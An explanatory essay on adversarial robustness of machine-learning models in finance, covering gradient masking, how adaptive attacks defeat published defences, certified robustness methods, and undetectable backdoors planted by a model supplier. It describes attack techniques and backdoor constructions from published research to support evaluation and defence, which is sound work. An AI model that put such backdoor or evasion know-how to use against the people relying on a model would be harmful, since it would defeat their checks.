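False alarms are another problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 card payments are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would raise 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones. A bank's fraud team might be able to check all 2,088, but a program that trades within seconds can't wait for a person to do so. Nehemya and colleagues also had trouble with false alarms in one of their share-price detectors.

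### Cleaning the input and hiding the gradient

Another option is to clean every input to try to remove any perturbation. Suppose a bank rounds each feature to the nearest 0.1 before passing it to its fraud model. The gradient with respect to the original input is zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a feature usually leaves its rounded value the same. PGD then has no direction to follow, so a tester might report that the attack never works.

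The attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the gradient. The one-step attack then changes the flagged payment from (0.3, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.3), as before. These values are multiples of 0.1, so rounding doesn't change them. The score is −0.15 and the payment goes through. Rounding is an example of gradient masking, where a defence hides the gradient but leaves the weakness in place.

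Athalye and colleagues identified three common causes. A cleaning step may have no usable gradient, like the rounding above. A defence may process inputs at random, so the gradient changes from one calculation to the next. Or it may use such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost zero or becomes extremely large. To attack a defence with a cleaning step, they ran the full defence to get the model's answer but calculated the gradient as if the step left the input unchanged. To attack a random defence, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

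They then tested the nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. The table shows some of the results.

| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |
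| Resizing and padding it at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Moving it towards more typical pictures | 46% | 9% |
| Coarse encoding of colour values | 50% | 0% |
| Coarse encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, compared with 30% in the last row. Adding the coarse encoding made adversarial training less effective because the encoding weakened the attacks that the network trained on.

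Cleaning an input can work when there is a known correct version to restore. The filter that undid disguised letters in company names worked because each name has one correct spelling. A slightly altered news-tone score can't be corrected this way because there is no reference value to look up.

Some financial models mask gradients by accident. A decision tree has a zero gradient almost everywhere, so it will look perfectly robust to a lender who tests it only with gradient attacks. Goldblum and colleagues suspected that their LSTM trading model also masked gradients.

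### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- a one-step attack works better than one with many steps
- a black-box attack works better than a white-box one
- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful
- an attack with no budget limit still fails on some inputs

The last sign revealed a problem with one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined. Its reported accuracy was nearly 40% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to half of its full range. Changes that large can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier should do better than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

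Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a popular version of adversarial training called TRADES also masks gradients under certain settings.

### Groups of models

A developer can also combine several models in the hope that an attack on one won't work on the others. This achieves little for linear models, because averaging their scores gives another linear model, which an attacker can target in the same way. Neural networks differ more, but attacks often transfer between them, and a white-box attacker can target the whole group at once.

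Tramèr and colleagues tested a group of networks trained to disagree about the wrong answers. In the original tests, which used ten steps of the PGD attack, the group had 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attack could make only small changes to the images. Most of this apparent robustness disappeared when Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack properly.

| Improvement to the attack (cumulative) | Accuracy left |
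|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per picture | 7% |
| A different type of attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| Repeated attempts with that attack | 0% |

Two other groups did no better. One fell from a reported 57% to under 5%, and the other, made up of three networks that voted on each answer, ended at 1.5%.

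Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 recent defences and substantially reduced the reported accuracy of every one. Nearly all of the 13 had already been tested against some adaptive attack, whereas almost no defence had been in 2017. But their inventors had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they made the selection before they knew the results.

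### Has testing improved since 2020?

Standard tests now catch many weak defences but still miss some. MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal values, appeared to improve three of the leading networks on RobustBench until someone tested it with an attack designed to account for it.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under an adaptive attack |
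|---|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| An earlier leader on CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Best on CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the network was slightly less robust with the add-on than without it. RobustBench invites adaptive tests for this reason, and its ranking uses the lower figures. Bunzel still describes the first network in the table as the most robust on CIFAR-10 and gives the 75.28% figure.

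Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field's problems are getting harder. After a decade of work, even robustness to small changes in pictures remains largely unsolved, and researchers have moved on to language models, where success is harder to define because people may disagree about whether a piece of text is harmful. There is no natural limit on how much an attacker may change a text, gradients are a poor guide to which words to change, and companies update their models without notice, so other researchers can't repeat a test. Some language-model defences have also turned out to be less robust than their original evaluations suggested.

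"Largely unsolved" is a fair description, although a rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10 is real progress. The argument applies only partly to trading agents, because it is easy to record whether an agent bought, sold or held, which makes success as easy to measure as it is for images. The lack of a natural limit on what an attacker can do is a bigger difficulty, since nobody can list all the false stories an attacker might publish.

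### What a sound test contains

A test should begin with a claim specific enough for someone else to disprove. For a price forecaster, the claim might be that the model is right on 53% of days with unaltered inputs, and on at least 51% when an attacker who knows its parameters changes the two market features by up to 0.02 standard deviations. The limit on the attacker's changes should fit the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) distinguishes defending a system against real attackers from measuring general progress in machine learning. A bank is defending against real attackers, so it should test the changes its customers can actually make, including large ones.

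The attack has to come after the defence is final, and the attacker should know how the defence works. If the developer then changes the defence, the test has to be repeated. Athalye and colleagues also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make the model more robust. Tramèr and colleagues recommend simple attacks on the whole system, run with enough steps and repeats that adding more doesn't change the result, plus at least one attack of a very different kind. They think nobody can automate this work, though AI agents that can write and adapt attack code may have changed that since 2020.

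Evaluators should count an input as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool a model on a different 40% of inputs, accuracy is 60% under either attack but only 20% against someone who can try both. Even this figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy. Computing the exact value is NP-hard in general, according to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, so no known method can do it efficiently for every network.

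Tekeste and colleagues recommend reporting clean and robust accuracy under equal budgets. Bunzel's comparison suggests that researchers should also include an ordinary model of the same design, to show how much the defence reduces performance.

In a financial test, the altered records must also obey the rules that link their fields, and the tester should try random changes of the same size as a control. The test needs enough data to detect small losses of accuracy. Over 1,000 trading days, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a firm might not be able to detect the 1.3-point loss in the example above.

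## What can be guaranteed, and what cannot?

Passing a good test shows only that a model resisted the attacks someone tried. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit, including changes nobody has thought of, would alter the model's prediction for a particular input. Researchers can now produce such proofs for large image networks, but only for small changes. They can also prove that a few poisoned training records would not have changed a prediction. Neither proof shows that the prediction is correct, and neither helps much against a supplier who builds a backdoor into the model.

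### Stable, but not necessarily right

Computing a certificate for a linear model takes one division. The three-feature price forecaster gave a score of 0.32 on the example day, and its three weights have a Euclidean length of 1.53. The score therefore can't fall by more than 1.53 for each unit of change in the input, so no change shorter than 0.32 / 1.53 = 0.21 can flip the forecast.

For large neural networks, finding the exact distance takes too long, so most methods compute a radius that is certainly safe but may be smaller than the true one. A method may therefore fail to certify an input even when no attack exists.

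Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right and for which the certificate covers the whole budget. Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy, which can't exceed it, and accuracy under the attacks tried, which can't be below it. On one set of network-traffic data, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that accuracy under attack was up to 30 points higher than certified accuracy. Part of that gap arose because accuracy under attack left out inputs that the model had already got wrong.

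Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that a certificate covers a prediction's stability, not its correctness. This matters a great deal for a weak predictor, such as the five-feature price model in the previous section, which was right 54.5% of the time. For a Euclidean budget of 0.2, 84% of its forecasts would be certified. About 47% of all forecasts would be certified and right, and 38% would be certified and wrong.

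### A vote among noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for a method that turns any model into one with certificates. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every feature of each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original model on each copy and count the answers.
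3. Return the most common answer.
4. Use the vote shares to calculate a radius R within which this majority answer can't change.

If the top answer gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

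The formula works because moving the input also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the move is short compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst model for the defender has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Against that model, a move of length d reduces the top answer's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). In the example, a move of 0.2 cuts the share from 90% to 68%, and a move of 0.32 cuts it to 50%, so nobody can prove a radius larger than 0.32 from the vote shares alone.

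With σ = 0.25, about 80% of noisy copies of the price forecaster's example day would produce a "rise" forecast, which gives R = 0.25 × 0.84 = 0.21. This is the exact distance to the boundary, so smoothing does not underestimate that distance when the model is linear. Smoothing also works with any model design, so a lender could use it with decision trees.

The true vote shares are unknown, and estimating them takes a lot of computing. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to put a cautious lower limit on its share, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. With σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote supports a radius of only 0.375 with 100 copies, compared with 0.95 with 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026)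 replaced much of the sampling with a direct calculation and made certification almost ten times faster. For a price model with 20 features, 100,000 runs take little computing.

If the vote is too close, the method gives no answer. This happened for 12% of photographs with 100 copies and for 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker may be able to cause this by pushing the vote towards a tie. A lender could pass an undecided application to a clerk, but a trading program would presumably do nothing, which may be what the attacker wants.

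### Limiting how steep the model is

A certificate can also come from a single run of the model. Suppose a network's class scores can't change by more than L for each unit of Euclidean distance. Brau and colleagues give the safe radius as

R = (top score − second score) / (L√2)

A good value for L is hard to find. Multiplying together each layer's maximum rate of change gives a safe value, but often one that is far too high. Suppose the first layer doubles one feature and the second layer doubles a different one. Each layer has a maximum rate of 2, so the product is 4, but the two layers together never change the output by more than twice the change in the input. Using 4 instead of 2 would make the certificate half as large as it should be.

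Designers avoid most of this loss by building every layer with a maximum rate of 1 and training the network to keep its top two scores far apart. This doesn't work for standard transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because their attention layers have no maximum rate. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those for older image networks. This method is therefore poorly suited to a trading agent that reads news.

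Another approach carries a range of possible values through the network, one layer at a time. In the fraud model, the flagged payment scored 0.2. If each feature can move by 0.05, the score stays between 0.025 and 0.375, so the payment is certain to remain flagged. If each can move by 0.1, the range is −0.15 to 0.55, so the method can't guarantee that the payment remains flagged. In a deep network the ranges tend to become too wide, because the method doesn't track which values move together. It is useful to a lender because each field can have its own limit, including zero for a field that the applicant can't edit.

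### How much can researchers certify now?

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a two-billion-parameter network with limited steepness. The table compares it on ImageNet with the smoothed networks of Cohen and colleagues.

| Method | Euclidean budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
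| Limited steepness, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Limited steepness, 2026 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a budget of 1.0, the new network is still well behind the smoothed network from 2019, but its guarantee is not subject to sampling error and takes one run instead of 100,000. The best earlier network of the new network's type in the paper's comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy at that budget.

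On CIFAR-10, a smaller version has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy. The certificate covers changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.14, enough to change every colour value by about two-thirds of one level. At three times that length, certified accuracy is 55.8%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 73.71% robust accuracy at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, which allows an attacker to change all 3,072 colour values by 8 levels each, a length of 1.74.

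### A budget for borrowers

A lender can reduce the agreement that smoothing requires by adding noise only to the fields that applicants can change. Suppose a model has 20 fields and the lender wants to cover changes of up to 0.1 in all of them at once. The largest such change has a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.45, so with σ = 0.25, 96% of the noisy copies must agree. If applicants can change only four of the fields, the length is 0.2 and 79% agreement is enough.

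Real lies are often much larger than that. To cover an applicant who overstates income by two standard deviations, the lender might set σ to 1 and would then need 98% agreement. The noise would be as large as the ordinary differences between borrowers, so the model would probably learn very little from income. For an invented news story, there is no useful way to measure the size of the change.

In a simplified version of the forecasting network that Anand and Pappas analysed, an attack could keep growing without setting off the alarm. A certificate that covers changes of size up to R gives no protection once such an attack exceeds R.

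### Certificates for numerical forecasts

When a model forecasts a number, almost any change to the input moves the output a little. The certificate is therefore a limit on the movement. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) replaces the forecast with its average over noisy copies, g(x), and looks for the largest R such that

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R

Here ε is the largest movement the user will accept, not the attacker's budget.

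Such limits can be too loose to be useful when the signal is weak. Cohen and colleagues cite a general result for models whose outputs have a fixed minimum and maximum. Suppose a model's forecasts of tomorrow's return always lie between −1% and +1%, its smoothed forecast is +0.1%, and σ is 0.25. For an input change of length 0.1, the result guarantees only that the smoothed forecast stays between −0.22% and +0.40%, so even its direction could change. The limit uses only two facts about the model, its range and its smoothed forecast, so a method that uses more information might give a tighter limit.

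Researchers have applied smoothing to time series. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) proved a guarantee for models that output a range of possible futures, and *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) extended smoothing to forecasts of several series at once. For models that sort time series into classes, *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) combined several predictions from a single network instead of training several networks. This makes the votes more consistent, which raises the lower limit on the winning class's share of them. There seems to be no published certificate for a model that forecasts share prices or exchange rates.

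### Splitting the training data among many models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to certify predictions against poisoning. A fixed formula assigns each training record to one of k groups, based only on the record's contents. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new case. An attacker who adds or removes one record affects only one group, and so changes at most one vote.

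Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 to approve a loan. Each changed vote cuts the lead by two, so 20 poisoned records could at worst produce a 50–50 tie. What happens then depends on the rule for ties. Levine and Feizi number the classes and give a tie to the class with the lower number. For two classes, the number of added or removed records that can't change the answer is

⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

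where t is 1 if the runner-up has the lower class number and 0 if it doesn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. The approval can withstand 20 poisoned records if "approve" has the lower number, and 19 if "reject" does. With more than two classes, the developer works this out for every rival and takes the smallest result.

An altered record counts as two changes, because altering it removes one record and adds another, possibly in a different group. A guarantee against 20 added records therefore covers only 10 altered ones.

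Unlike the TRIM filter, this method doesn't require the developer to guess how many records are false. It also covers backdoors that rely on poisoned records, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. If the vote on an input that contains the trigger is lopsided enough, models trained on clean data would have given the same answer.

The guarantees vary greatly with the task. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 added or removed training images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. If the attacker can change only labels, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, and the CIFAR-10 guarantee rises to over 300 changed labels.

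Each model sees only a small part of the data, which lowers its accuracy. A lender with 1,000 past loans and 30 defaults would have ten loans in each of 100 groups, and about three-quarters of the groups would contain no defaults. A lender with a million loans could split them with much less loss of accuracy. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible, no other defence can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

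Some newer certificates don't require splitting. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds how far poisoned records could push the parameters during training. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives exact answers for ordinary training, though such exact methods usually become slow for large models.

If a forecaster trains on overlapping 30-day windows of market prices, one false price appears in 30 training examples, which could fall into 30 different groups. A certificate that covers 20 changed records would not cover that one false price. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows that the method still works when records depend on one another, as long as each item's group doesn't depend on the value of any other item. For prices, the developer could assign whole calendar quarters to groups and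 drop every window that crosses from one quarter into the next, so that each price affects only one vote.

### A backdoor that nobody can find

Splitting the data doesn't help a bank that buys a finished model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. For a fee, the company secretly tells applicants how to change a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan. The bank tests the model on its own past loans and finds nothing wrong, because such alterations almost never occur by chance.

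Their first construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check that treats some digits of the application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the company wants. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, a bank that can only submit applications could never find one on which the honest and altered models differ, though a bank that can read the model's code might notice the signature check.

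The second construction is hidden even from a bank that has all the parameters and the training data. The company trains the model exactly as agreed, but replaces the random numbers in the first layer with numbers that contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are too hard even for quantum computers. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't apply to large pretrained models, though *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has since extended the general idea to deep networks.

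Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a roadblock to certifying robustness, because a backdoored model can look identical to a robust one even though every input to the backdoored model has an adversarial example. The certificates above remain valid, since a steepness limit that the bank calculates from the parameters it received is true whoever supplied them. But for the networks the proof covers, no efficient method can certify honest models against changes as large as the backdoor's, because it would also distinguish honest models from backdoored ones, which the proof rules out. A bank that wants certificates should therefore insist on a type of model designed to be certified.

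An attacker who can only supply false training records is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that poisoned labels alone can't install a backdoor with this kind of secrecy. If training can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. However, the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't provide a way to do that.

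### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank could run a suspect model on noisy copies of each application. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this removes backdoors that rely on changes much smaller than the noise, but a supplier who knows the noise level can design the backdoor to use larger changes. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adds that a supplier who wants a particular person approved can corrupt the answers for every application close to that person's. The model would then give the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies, and the bank would have a valid certificate that small changes to the application don't alter that answer.

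Their method estimates the suspect application's risk from the model's predictions for other applications, instead of using its prediction for the suspect one. Suppose the true risk is close to a linear function of the features. The bank picks two random applications that lie on a straight line with the suspect one, at distances of 2 and 3 from it. If the model predicts risks of 0.50 and 0.55 for them, the risk rises by 0.05 per unit of distance, so the bank estimates the suspect application's risk at 0.40. The bank repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median estimate. This is safe whether or not the model has a backdoor, because the supplier can't corrupt the predictions for many random applications without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the bank can measure.

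The extrapolation magnifies ordinary errors. If each of the two answers is off by 0.01, the result could be off by 0.05. In the basic method, the magnification grows in proportion to the number of features. The proof also assumes applications are spread evenly over a known region, but those from real borrowers cluster. Other versions of the method handle curved relationships, or shallow decision trees with only yes-or-no inputs.

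Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. The method saves the most work when a model has very many features, because learning a linear function from scratch takes at least about as many examples as there are features. A bank with a few thousand past loans and 20 features for each would do better to fit its own linear model.
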